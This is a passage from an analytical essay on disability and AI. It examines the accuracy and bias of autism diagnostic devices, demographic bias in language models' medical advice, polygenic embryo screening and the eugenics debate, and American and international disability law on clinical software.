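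The researchers then held the scoring constant and tested it on 370 other children. Sensitivity stayed at about 81 per cent, and specificity fell from 89.9 to 82.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the test detects a real difference, though perhaps not only autism. In the second study, the autistic children were on average more than five months older than the others, a large gap at age two, and their language was well behind. *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm*, a study of a shorter test in Qatar, notes that gaze scores also vary with a child's general development.

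Jones and colleagues write that "disability is a cocreation" of a person and their surroundings, and that the same person may be severely disabled in one setting and hardly at all in another. Supporters of the relational or biopsychosocial model could agree. But EarliPoint measures only the child. It compares each child's behaviour with that of most non-autistic children, much as Quetelet compared soldiers with the average man, and a difference counts towards a diagnosis even if it causes the child no difficulty.

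In March 2026 the FDA raised the upper age limit for EarliPoint, an autism diagnostic device, from 30 months to just under eight years and accepted a new "borderline" result. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), which reproduces the agency's summary, reports on 1,064 children, but the analysis left out 252 because the experts were unsure of their own diagnoses. Of the 394 autistic children who remained, the device identified 272, classed 55 as borderline and missed 67. The headline sensitivity of 80.2 per cent leaves out the borderline children, and counting them as not identified lowers it to 69.0 per cent.

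A borderline result is better for a parent than a wrong negative, but a borderline category can also improve a device's figures without identifying any more autistic children. In the youngest group, EarliPoint identified the same 117 autistic children with and without the category. Sensitivity rose from 78.0 to 84.8 per cent because 12 autistic children with borderline results were left out of the calculation.

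Leaving out the uncertain diagnoses has a similar effect. In a separate 2023 report on the original trial of 475 young children, Jones and others found a sensitivity of 71.0 per cent among all the children and 78.0 per cent among those whose diagnosis the experts were sure of, but a clinic has to assess the difficult cases too. Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrician who was not involved in the research, said in The Transmitter's article *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* that established tests for this age group do better. Those tests require a trained examiner, however, whereas a technician can run EarliPoint.

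In March 2026 the Australian company BlinkLab (2026) began a trial of a smartphone test for autism at ten American hospitals. BlinkLab reported that in an earlier pilot with 485 children the test had a sensitivity of 83.7 per cent and a specificity of 84.7 per cent, and said that the FDA's minimum for both was 65 per cent. A device that just met that minimum would miss about a third of autistic children.

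### The same test in a clinic and in the whole population

A positive result means less when fewer of the children tested are autistic. EarliPoint's sensitivity is 69.0 per cent and its specificity is 84.9 per cent if borderline results count as negative. Suppose that 30 per cent of the children at a specialist clinic are autistic, and 3 per cent of children in the general population, which is close to the latest American figure of one in 31. Doctors call a test's precision its positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence:

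precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For 10,000 children in each setting, the results would be:

| | Specialist clinic (30%) | General screening (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 3,000 | 300 |
| Autistic, positive result | 2,070 | 207 |
| Autistic, missed | 930 | 93 |
| Not autistic, positive result | 1,057 | 1,465 |
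| Positive results that are correct | 66% | 12% |
| Negative results that are correct | 86% | 99% |

Two out of three positive results are right in the clinic, compared with about one in eight in general screening. Negative results in general screening are right 99 per cent of the time, but this is only a small improvement on assuming that no child is autistic, which would be right for 97 per cent of these children.

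Screening children in the general population would give somewhat different figures. Most of them have no developmental problem, so the device might wrongly flag fewer of them, but autistic children nobody has worried about may be harder to detect. Zwaigenbaum pointed out that nobody had yet evaluated EarliPoint for screening, and the FDA has authorised it only for children someone is concerned about.

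Some false positives do more harm than others. All 15 children with a false positive in the Canvas Dx trial had another developmental condition and might have benefited from similar help. In general screening, many wrongly flagged children would have no condition at all, and they would join the same waiting list as the autistic children.

### When the clinician is the standard

All these figures are calculated as if the specialist's diagnosis were correct. In the Canvas Dx trial, the second specialist agreed with the first only 79 per cent of the time. Random disagreement of this kind makes any device look less accurate than it is. Consistent mistakes by specialists are more dangerous, because software can learn them.

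Megerian and colleagues acknowledge that American clinicians diagnose autism less often and later in girls, Black children and Hispanic children. In a 2017 review by Rachel Loomes and colleagues, studies that counted existing diagnoses found about 4.6 autistic males for every autistic female, while studies that assessed a whole population found about 3.3, so it seems that many autistic girls never get a diagnosis.

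The specialist's diagnosis is a proxy label, like the diagnosis codes in benefits software, so a better device can look worse than one that copies the specialists. Suppose 100 girls in a trial are autistic and the specialists recognise 80 of them. If a device found all 100, the researchers would count the 20 girls the specialists missed as false positives.

The Canvas Dx trial broke its results down by sex and ethnicity. Children with more than one ethnic background appear in more than one row:

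| Group | Children | No clear result | Autistic children with a clear result who tested positive | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 154 | 71% | 12 of 13 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Boys | 271 | 67% | 51 of 51 | 51 of 58 (88%) |
| Black | 77 | 65% | 19 of 19 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hispanic | 75 | 61% | 14 of 14 | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Non-Hispanic white | 259 | 71% | 27 of 28 | 27 of 37 (73%) |

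Megerian and colleagues reported no difference between groups because the confidence intervals overlapped, though they accept that the trial was too small to settle the matter. Groups can differ even when their intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test comparing the girls' positive results with the boys' gives a p-value of about 0.02. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the difference very well, although one such result is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

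Part of the gap may arise because a smaller share of the girls than of the boys were autistic, which would make a larger share of the girls' positive results wrong even if the device worked equally well for both sexes. The specialists may also have missed autism in some of the eight girls whose positive results they judged wrong. The trial offers no way to distinguish these explanations, because the specialists' opinion was its only standard.

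Jones and colleagues found no significant difference by sex for EarliPoint, and *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports the same for the first 254 prescriptions of Canvas Dx. Both findings are limited because a device's results can match clinicians' diagnoses equally often for boys and girls even if both miss autism in the same girls. Researchers could check for this by following every child for several years, including those for whom both the device and the specialist ruled out autism, and having clinicians who know how autism appears in girls reassess them.

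### Autism from a photograph of the eye

The way researchers collect their data can also make a useless test look perfect. In December 2023, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University in Seoul reported in *JAMA Network Open* that software could detect autism from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They used images of 1,890 eyes from 958 children and teenagers, half of them from autistic participants. The software made no mistakes on the images held back for testing. This perfect score was a reason for suspicion because specialists often disagree about who is autistic.

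The researchers photographed the autistic participants between April and October 2022, but took the comparison images from hospital archives going back to 2007. Cameras, lighting and file processing could easily have differed between the two sets, and software could learn to recognise those differences without learning anything about autism. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that software can learn such differences. Their software almost always identified which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray, and software trained to find pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from a new hospital.

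Two of Kim and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The software still scored perfectly when they cropped each image to the tenth around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They thought the optic disc might differ in autism, but traces of a particular camera would also remain in the cropped image. When they used only the photographs taken in 2022 to predict how severe each autistic participant's symptoms were, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This drop would be expected if the difference between the two sets of photographs had produced the perfect score, though severity may also be harder to detect.

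To replicate the result convincingly, researchers would need to photograph autistic and non-autistic children with the same camera, in the same room and over the same months, then test the software at another hospital. No independent team appears to have done this and confirmed the original result. The idea still attracts interest, and The Star's *A teenager just turned eye scans into an AI test for autism* (2026) describes a tool that 17-year-old Edward Kang developed from a school project. EarliPoint's studies compared the two groups in a more trustworthy way, because autistic and non-autistic children took the same test under the same procedure.

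### Who has the authority to define autism?

In "Automating Autism" (2020), Os Keyes studied how AI researchers write about autism and found that they often portray autistic people as asocial and barely capable of making choices or speaking for themselves. Doctors who believe this have little reason to listen to what an autistic person says about their own life, and software that detects autism from gaze or movement doesn't require them to listen at all. Keyes's objection, which better data would not answer, is that such tools move authority further away from autistic people, towards medicine and a supposedly objective machine.

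An audit for bias would not detect the harm of leaving autistic people with no say in what counts as autism, because a diagnostic device could do this and still be equally accurate for girls, boys and every ethnic group.

The argument applies more strongly to adults than to the children these devices are for, since a two-year-old cannot explain much about being autistic. If there were a similar gaze test for adults, a woman who had taught herself, with great effort, to make eye contact might get a normal result, and her doctor might then believe the result over her. With young children, a device can even give a family more authority. Megerian and colleagues cite research in which about 60 per cent of children who failed an autism screening test received neither a referral nor a diagnosis from their doctor. Such a doctor would find a positive result from an authorised device harder to dismiss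 than a mother's worries.

The main reply to Keyes is that families are waiting for diagnoses now. American families may wait 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis, and girls, children who are poor or not white, and those in rural areas wait longer. Without a diagnosis, a child may not qualify for therapy or extra help at school. If doctors refuse to use an imperfect device, much of the harm will fall on the children whom the present system serves worst.

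The benefit of an earlier diagnosis depends on what follows it. Sohl and colleagues cite a trial suggesting that treatment works better if it starts at 18 months than at 27 months. But when a large 2020 review led by Micheal Sandbank counted only randomised trials and outcomes that the assessors' expectations could not have affected, it found no significant benefit from any type of early intervention. Many autistic adults object to therapies that train children to suppress harmless habits such as hand-flapping. A diagnosis could lead to one of those therapies, or to a quieter classroom and help with speech. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether children assessed with Canvas Dx or EarliPoint are better off years later.

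Supporters also hope these devices will give specialists more time for complicated cases. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt that this will happen in medicine generally. They argue that hospitals tend to use any time saved to see more patients, because it is easier to count patients than to measure care. A shorter queue would be welcome, but a girl with an indeterminate result might not get the long appointment her diagnosis needs.

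### Language models and disabled patients

Doctors and patients also ask general language models for medical advice. Mentioning a disability could change the advice a model gives about unrelated health problems. A model might learn diagnostic overshadowing from the notes of doctors who did it. Binkley and colleagues also worry about the language in medical records, where clinicians have called disabled patients "feeble", "childlike" or "bed-bound". A model trained on such records may repeat those words to the next doctor.

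Researchers can test for this as Reiss and his colleagues tested clinicians, by changing only the disability in a written case. Mahmud Omar and colleagues used the same method for other characteristics in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, each in 32 versions that differed only in details such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexuality. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

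Omar and colleagues found that the models recommended too much care for some patients and too little for others. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often as was clinically justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. These models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better or worse.

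There is much less evidence about disability. Urbina, Vu and Nguyen (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini write descriptions of people, patients and athletes, with and without a disability. Both models described the disabled people as having significantly fewer favourable qualities and more limitations. This resembles the low opinion of disabled lives that Iezzoni and colleagues found among doctors. But Urbina, Vu and Nguyen did not ask the models for treatment decisions, so their results do not show how many disabled patients would miss a scan or receive an unnecessary referral.

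Disability is also harder to test than income, because sometimes it should change the advice. A pounding headache in someone with a high spinal cord injury can signal a sudden, dangerous rise in blood pressure. If a model gave this person the same advice it gives other people, to rest and take a painkiller, the patient could die. But a wheelchair user with chest pain needs a heart tracing as much as anyone else. Before running the experiment, researchers would need experienced clinicians, and preferably disabled people too, to agree which differences are justified in each case.

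They would also have to count overtreatment and undertreatment separately. Suppose that mentioning a disability makes a model drop a necessary scan for 10 patients out of 100 and add an unnecessary one for 10 others. The total number of scans would not change, so a comparison of averages would show no bias, even though 20 patients had received worse advice.

Even a good experiment of this kind could not show what happens in a clinic, where a doctor may notice bad advice and ignore it. Binkley and colleagues fear that doctors will instead follow bad predictions of survival. Once a prediction of poor survival is in the patient's record, an insurer may also use it to refuse payment, and the patient may never learn that it exists.

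The same commentary suggests that these systems could be more useful if they had information about local services and recommended them to patients. Someone who has just become disabled, for example, may need a centre for independent living more than another prescription. Researchers could test such recommendations directly by checking how many patients contacted the service and whether it could take them.

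## Is AI-assisted genetic screening a return to eugenics?

Diagnostic software assesses people who have already been born. Genetic screening can lead parents not to have a child with a particular condition, which is why some critics compare it with eugenics. State sterilisation programmes also aimed to reduce the number of disabled people, but officials decided who would be sterilised. With screening, parents usually decide, often using results from a private laboratory.

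### What clinics and companies offer

From about ten weeks of pregnancy, a laboratory can test fragments of fetal DNA in the woman's blood. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that genetic testing at this stage reliably detects an extra copy of chromosome 21 (which causes Down syndrome), 18 or 13. The blood test only estimates a probability, so a woman with a positive result needs a further test, such as amniocentesis, to confirm it.

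Some blood tests also look for small missing pieces of chromosome, and these results are harder to interpret. Scientific American's *New Prenatal Genetic Screens Pose Underappreciated Ethical Dilemmas* gives the example of a deletion called 22q11.2, which has more than 180 possible symptoms. At least one person in 4,000 has it, and it may be much more common.

No prenatal test can diagnose autism. *Prenatal genomics and autism* (Shateri, 2026) cites research that found damaging new mutations in 72 autism-linked genes in 4.0 per cent of autistic people and 0.5 per cent of a comparison group. If 3 per cent of children are autistic, only about one in five fetuses with such a mutation would be autistic as children. A test for these mutations would also miss 96 per cent of autistic children.

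Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have their embryos tested before a doctor transfers one to the womb. An embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory checks them for a single-gene disorder such as cystic fibrosis. Adults can also find out whether they carry a gene for such a disorder. Punnett thought eugenists would have to find the carriers. Geneticists can now do so, but couples use the information to plan their own families.

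Since 2019, companies have also sold polygenic scores for embryos. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the risk of conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and schizophrenia. Parents can then choose the embryo with the lowest estimated risk.

### Where machine learning is used

Much of this work involves little AI. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, calculated breast cancer scores for 1,722 embryos at a Chinese clinic. Standard statistical software filled gaps in each embryo's DNA data, using the parents' DNA and a reference collection of genomes. The score itself was a weighted sum:

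score = sum of (weight of each variant × number of copies the embryo carries)

A spreadsheet could do this calculation, but machine learning can help with the steps before it. Some laboratories use neural networks to identify variants in raw DNA data, and researchers use statistical learning methods to set the weights, sometimes for millions of variants at once. They usually do this by comparing people who have a recorded diagnosis with people who don't. The diagnosis is therefore a proxy label, and a score for schizophrenia partly predicts who will see a psychiatrist and receive that diagnosis.

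AI has a larger role in grading photographs of embryos. Wang and colleagues used a conventional scale that rates an embryo's expansion and the quality of its cells, but other clinics use neural networks to grade the images. In a 2024 trial led by Peter Illingworth, which included 1,066 patients, 46.5 per cent became pregnant when software chose the embryo and 48.2 per cent when embryologists chose. The trial did not show that the software was as good as the embryologists. Such software is designed to predict pregnancy, not disability, though it may give lower grades to embryos with extra chromosomes because many such embryos fail to develop.

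### How much a polygenic score can change

Geneticists often model a disease by assuming that everyone has some liability to it, made up of genetic and other influences, and that people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. A polygenic score measures only part of the genetic influence. For schizophrenia, it explains about 7 per cent of the variation in liability. The variance in scores among embryos from the same parents is also only half that among unrelated people.

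*PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to estimate what a couple could gain. In one example, one parent has schizophrenia and the couple has an average of four embryos with normal chromosomes. Each embryo has a 50 per cent chance of being born if transferred, so the couple is in effect choosing between about two potential children. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces the child's risk of schizophrenia from 7.95 to 6.43 per cent.

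That is a relative reduction of 19 per cent, but an absolute reduction of 1.52 percentage points. About 66 such couples would have to select embryos this way to prevent one case (1 ÷ 0.0152). The effect is small because sibling embryos' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.19 on the liability scale (√(0.07 ÷ 2)), so choosing the lower-scoring of two embryos reduces liability by only about 0.1.

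The same researchers give other examples:

| Situation | Risk without selection | Risk with selection | Couples per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, one parent affected | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 |
| Type 1 diabetes, one child already affected and both parents with high scores, five embryos | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 |
| Coronary artery disease, excluding embryos in the top tenth of risk, two potential births | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 |

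Earlier estimates were more favourable, partly because they assumed every transferred embryo would be born. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) calculated that an ordinary couple choosing among five such embryos could cut the child's risk of schizophrenia by 52 per cent, which would raise the chance of avoiding the disease from 99 to 99.5 per cent. A company could truthfully advertise that it halves the risk, but many customers would probably imagine a much larger benefit.

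A diagnostic threshold can also make a small change look large. Lencz and colleagues cite an estimate that choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. If doctors diagnosed "cognitive impairment" in everyone with an IQ below 70, raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would reduce the number diagnosed by about a third. Most of the people no longer diagnosed would need nearly as much help as before.

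The case for polygenic selection is strongest for a common disease that runs strongly in the family. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, a 2025 study from the company Herasight, estimates that choosing among ten embryos could lower the risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 to 20 percentage points when both parents have the disease. That would be a substantial benefit, but few couples have ten embryos.

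All these figures come from models, because the first children selected this way are still too young to have developed most of the diseases. Selection also leaves substantial risk. In *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection*, Grebe, Khushf and colleagues (2023) report that 16 per cent of people in the lowest-scoring tenth for coronary artery disease still develop it, while more than half of those in the highest tenth never receive a diagnosis.

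### Lower accuracy outside European populations

Most scores are based on DNA from people with European ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on other groups in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The percentages below compare the scores' accuracy in each group with their accuracy in people of European ancestry.

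| Genetic ancestry | Average across traits | Cognition and education |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 54% | 43% |
| East Asian | 31% | 15% |
| African | 28% | 12% |

The benefit of choosing an embryo is proportional to the square root of this accuracy. With 28 per cent of the accuracy, a couple would get roughly half the reduction in liability (√0.28 ≈ 0.53), probably for the same price. Accuracy varies by trait, and Herasight's researchers report better results in African and East Asian populations than earlier methods achieved.

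### Sales and professional advice

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics sold embryo scores in 2025. Orchid charged about $2,500 per embryo, on top of the cost of IVF. Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

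Nucleus also says its AI can find a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*). If that means the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, parents who chose the top embryo instead of one at random would gain about half that on average, and only if the predictions were accurate. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for disease, height, IQ and eye colour. The company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

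Professional bodies accept testing embryos for serious single-gene disorders but oppose the commercial use of polygenic scores. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises clinics not to offer the scores and would allow them only in supervised research. Its 2026 paper, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, says early use could reinforce ableist assumptions and that selecting for traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Grebe and colleagues, writing for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, also conclude that clinics should not offer the scores. The European Society of Human Genetics calls their clinical use unproven and unethical, and ESHRE, the European fertility society, supports that position.

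### Does selection insult disabled people?

In a 2000 essay, the bioethicists Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch summarized what they called the disability rights critique of prenatal testing. Asch (2003) quotes the summary in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing*. Its proponents argue that discrimination is the main problem disabled people face, and that prenatal diagnosis reinforces the medical model by treating the disability itself as the problem. They also argue that parents who select against a disability often misunderstand what life with a disabled child would be like.

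The expressivist objection, which is part of this critique, holds that selecting against a disability expresses a negative judgement about people who already have it. Scientific American's *Unnatural selection* quotes Asch's objection that "a single trait stands in for the whole". Parents who wanted a baby may learn one fact about the fetus and decide they don't need to know anything else. Asch supported women's right to abortion, including after a prenatal test, and wanted to change how doctors offer testing.

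The philosopher Peter Singer replied that a couple who want only two children may reasonably want both to have the best prospects, and may prefer to "start again" if a fetus has Down syndrome. He also argued that some limits would remain in any society, since someone with paralysed legs can't go ice skating. Asch answered that a good life needs worthwhile options, not the largest possible number of them, and that never having an ability is different from losing it. This answer and Finkelstein's similar argument about blindness are much weaker for a disease that causes constant pain.

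The expressivist objection is also weak against individual parents, whose reasons vary. Mary Ann Baily, whom Asch quotes, thought a disabled child could have a fulfilling life but expected disability to make life harder for the child and the family. A woman might end a pregnancy because she already cares for a disabled son and cannot manage more, which doesn't imply that his life is worth less.

The objection is stronger against a screening programme, because officials choose which conditions to include and may publicly count fewer disabled births as a success. Disabled people can reasonably take that as a judgement about them. The bioethicist Bonnie Steinbock replied that a society can try to prevent disability and still support disabled people, and noted that prenatal screening spread in the period when the Americans with Disabilities Act became law. This is evidence that prevention and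 support can coexist, but it can't show whether attitudes would have improved faster without screening.

Even if selection expresses a negative judgement, critics still have to explain how it wrongs anyone. *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection* argues that theories of equality based on how people relate to one another can explain this, though with important limitations.

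### Should parents choose the best life?

In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed procreative beneficence, the moral principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. He applied it to traits such as intelligence as well as to disease. He did not want the state to enforce it.

When a parent chooses one embryo over another, a different child is born, so nobody is cured. Defenders of the principle of procreative beneficence can accept this and still say that parents have a reason to prefer the better life. But parents would need to know which life will be better, and research on the disability paradox suggests that outsiders' predictions about disabled lives are often wrong.

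A child's prospects also depend on how other people treat them. In a racist society, a child with darker skin might have a harder life, so the principle would seem to require parents to choose a lighter-skinned one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out that it might also require parents to choose girls, since women live longer. Supporters can answer that society should fix racism instead of selecting children to suit it. Someone who accepts the social model would give the same answer about many disabilities.

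With present polygenic scores, the principle has little practical force. A 1.5-point reduction in one risk is a reason for a couple already having IVF to prefer one embryo, but a poor reason for a fertile woman to go through IVF, which has its own risks for her and the child. Savulescu co-wrote a 2022 paper whose title called these scores "not ready for prime time".

### Is the choice free?

Supporters of selection often say that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. On that view, genetic screening is not a return to eugenics, because parents can refuse a test and can still have children whatever the result, whereas Carrie Buck was sterilized against her will after her diagnosis. This is a large difference. A couple may lose money or a usable embryo because of a mistaken polygenic score, but the score does not lead to forced surgery.

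Critics reply that parents can face pressure even when no law compels them. If support for disabled children is scarce, a poor couple may end a pregnancy that richer parents would continue. Insurance does not cover polygenic tests, so wealthier parents can also afford more genetic selection. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

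Denmark gives families far more generous public support than the United States does, yet a larger share of Danish women end the pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome. Denmark has offered free screening to all pregnant women since 2004, and more than 95 per cent of those who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. A 2012 review by Jaime Natoli and colleagues put the American figure at about 67 per cent. These figures do not fit a simple explanation based on scarce support. However, religion, abortion laws and differences in who takes the tests could explain the gap, so the comparison cannot show that support makes no difference to an individual couple.

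The evidence on counselling is more worrying. Genetic counsellors are supposed to help people decide without steering them. In 2012 Ellyn Farrelly and colleagues analysed 93 recorded sessions with simulated patients and found that counsellors concentrated on testing and medical facts and said much less about what life with a disability is like. *Genetic Testing and the Rush to Perfection*, a 2019 report by the US National Council on Disability, found that counsellors face few requirements to learn about disability and increasingly work for testing companies.

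Counsellors could tell parents about a 2011 survey by Brian Skotko and colleagues, in which nearly 99 per cent of 284 people with Down syndrome said they were happy with their lives. The researchers recruited them through Down syndrome organisations, and only people able to answer could take part, so the figure probably overstates happiness among people with the condition as a whole. Parents would still learn how some people with Down syndrome feel about their lives, which a list of heart defects and developmental delays leaves out. A counsellor who gives only the medical facts may influence the parents' decision without intending to.

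Parents who want a disabled child have less freedom. Some deaf couples would welcome a deaf child. ASRM's *Transfer of embryos affected by monogenic conditions* (2025) concludes that in most cases a doctor may ethically either transfer an embryo with a serious genetic disorder or refuse to. British law forbids clinics to prefer an embryo with a known abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious disability over one without it. Here the state does restrict reproductive choice because of a diagnosis, although the couple may still conceive without IVF.

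## Which laws and design choices reduce the harm?

British law limits which embryos a clinic may choose because of a diagnosis, but most disability law limits what governments, doctors and companies may do to disabled people. How much it helps depends on the kind of harm. For example, a ban on discrimination would not have corrected the coding errors in Arkansas, and a right to see the formula would not protect a patient whose doctor thinks her life is not worth saving.

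### The UN convention

The United Nations adopted its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. According to the preamble, disability "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers". This view is close to the biopsychosocial model and hard to reconcile with a benefit that puts pathology first when deciding eligibility.

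Most countries have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, but the United States has only signed it. A UN committee monitors the countries that have ratified, but it cannot overrule them. In 2016 the committee found that Britain's welfare reforms had led to grave or systematic violations of disabled people's rights. The British government rejected the findings and kept the Work Capability Assessment.

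Gerard Quinn, then the UN's independent expert on disability rights, applied the convention to AI in *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021), a report for the Human Rights Council's session in early 2022. He warned that AI had begun to control access to benefits. In one of his examples, the Austrian employment agency's software lowered disabled jobseekers' employability scores, and the agency then gave them less help. A supporter of the social model would expect the agency to give them more help, because people whom employers turn away need it. Austria had suspended the software while a court considered it.

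Quinn also argued that designers should consider reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments for an individual, before anyone asks for it. For example, an agency that introduces automated telephone interviews can predict that some applicants will be deaf or unable to speak, so it should offer another way to apply from the start.

He recommended that governments buy only systems that respect human rights, consult disabled people's organisations throughout, and consider a moratorium on the riskiest uses. He could find no national law written specifically to protect disabled people from discriminatory AI. He found only a handful of complaints and lawsuits, but people can't complain about software they don't know an agency used.

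### Design led by disabled people

Newman-Griffis and colleagues want disabled people to lead the design of systems that affect them. They complain that designers usually ask for feedback on an idea they have already settled on, and often treat any disabled person as able to speak for all. They criticise gloves that translate sign language into speech, because a Deaf person has to wear the equipment so that hearing people do not have to change how they communicate. The gloves also track only the hands, although signers use their faces for grammar, a problem a Deaf designer could have pointed out before anyone built them.

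Binkley and colleagues also want disabled people to help govern AI in health care. Neither article compares systems designed by disabled people with other systems, so the claim that their leadership produces fairer decisions is plausible but untested.

Scotland's disability benefits are a better-documented case, though not one about software. When Scotland took over these benefits from the British government, it recruited more than 2,400 people with experience of claiming to advise on the new system. Its Adult Disability Payment began replacing PIP in 2022. Scotland stopped using private contractors for assessments, and its staff now help to collect evidence from professionals and interview claimants only when they can't decide without doing so. Ministers had already promised some of these changes, so they did not all result from the claimants' advice. The reform changed the experience of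 claiming much more than it changed eligibility, because Scotland kept most of PIP's activities and points, partly so that people could move safely from one benefit to the other.

Consultation can also fail. Idaho chose its replacement questionnaire with a group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers, and still has no working tool.

### American rules on medical treatment

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include most American hospitals. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services added a rule that a hospital may not refuse clinically appropriate treatment because of a stereotype, because it thinks the patient will be a burden, or because it thinks a disabled person's life is worth less. The rule also covers organ transplants and emergency rationing.

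The department (HHS) gives examples in its guide to the rule. A doctor would probably break the law by refusing a ventilator to someone with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia on the grounds that the patient's quality of life would be poor even after recovery. A doctor would probably also break it by offering only sterilisation to a woman with an intellectual disability who had asked for contraception. The rule also bars child welfare agencies from taking a child away solely because of the mother's IQ score, which is a poor guide to how well she can look after the child.

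Doctors may still refuse a treatment that they reasonably judge, on the best available evidence, to be inappropriate for that patient. They need this freedom, but it makes prejudice hard to prove. A doctor who thinks a paralysed man's life is worth less can say that the man's prognosis is poor, and software that overestimates his frailty would provide a number to support that claim.

The treatment rule is still in force in December 2026, but HHS may change it. Disability Scoop's *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026) reports that in May the department delayed the rule's deadlines for accessible websites and said it would consider reopening the substance of the whole rule.

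In September, a federal court in Texas removed the regulation's provisions on community integration, which means providing services in people's own homes and communities instead of in institutions where possible. The Justice Department had declined to defend the provisions, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026). The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, an American legal advocacy group, and its allies point out in *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) that the order leaves the rest of the regulation and the underlying statute unchanged. But the order removes a protection that matters to people like those in Arkansas, whose hours of care keep them out of nursing homes.

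A third change concerns who counts as disabled. Section 504 generally protects anyone whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, but Congress excluded some diagnoses by name, including "gender identity disorders not resulting from physical impairments", no matter how much they limit someone's life. On 30 October 2026 HHS issued a rule that applies this exclusion to gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their sex and gender identity differ. DREDF (2026) replies that gender dysphoria is a separate diagnosis and that courts have refused to exclude it automatically in 26 of 31 decisions since 2013.

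Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2024 rule has changed how doctors treat disabled patients. Alabama withdrew its ventilator plan in 2020 after a complaint under disability law, which suggests that such complaints can remove written policies, though unwritten preferences are much harder to find.

### American rules on clinical software

A second 2024 HHS rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids health care organisations to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". Organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure disability, race, sex or age, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. These duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). They were still in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, in July 2026. HHS has stopped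 enforcing some other parts of the regulation that a court struck down, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concern sex discrimination.

The duty to identify risky tools has a large gap because it depends on a tool's inputs. The program that used cost in place of need did not use race as an input, so a hospital would have had no duty to identify it on that basis. A model that predicts frailty from walking speed and past operations might also fall outside the duty. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to both, but someone would first have to discover the problem. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) similarly noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. HHS could close the gap by requiring hospitals to compare a tool's results for disabled and other patients, whatever its inputs.

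Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, says the rule covers tools, including paper flowcharts, used to judge medical necessity or eligibility for certain care, but only in clinical decisions that affect patient care. The rule may not cover a formula like Idaho's, which sets a yearly budget for support at home.

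Hospitals may also be unsure what counts as a reasonable effort. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was undergoing a major reorganisation. There is no public evidence yet that the rule has reduced discrimination.

### The EU's AI Act

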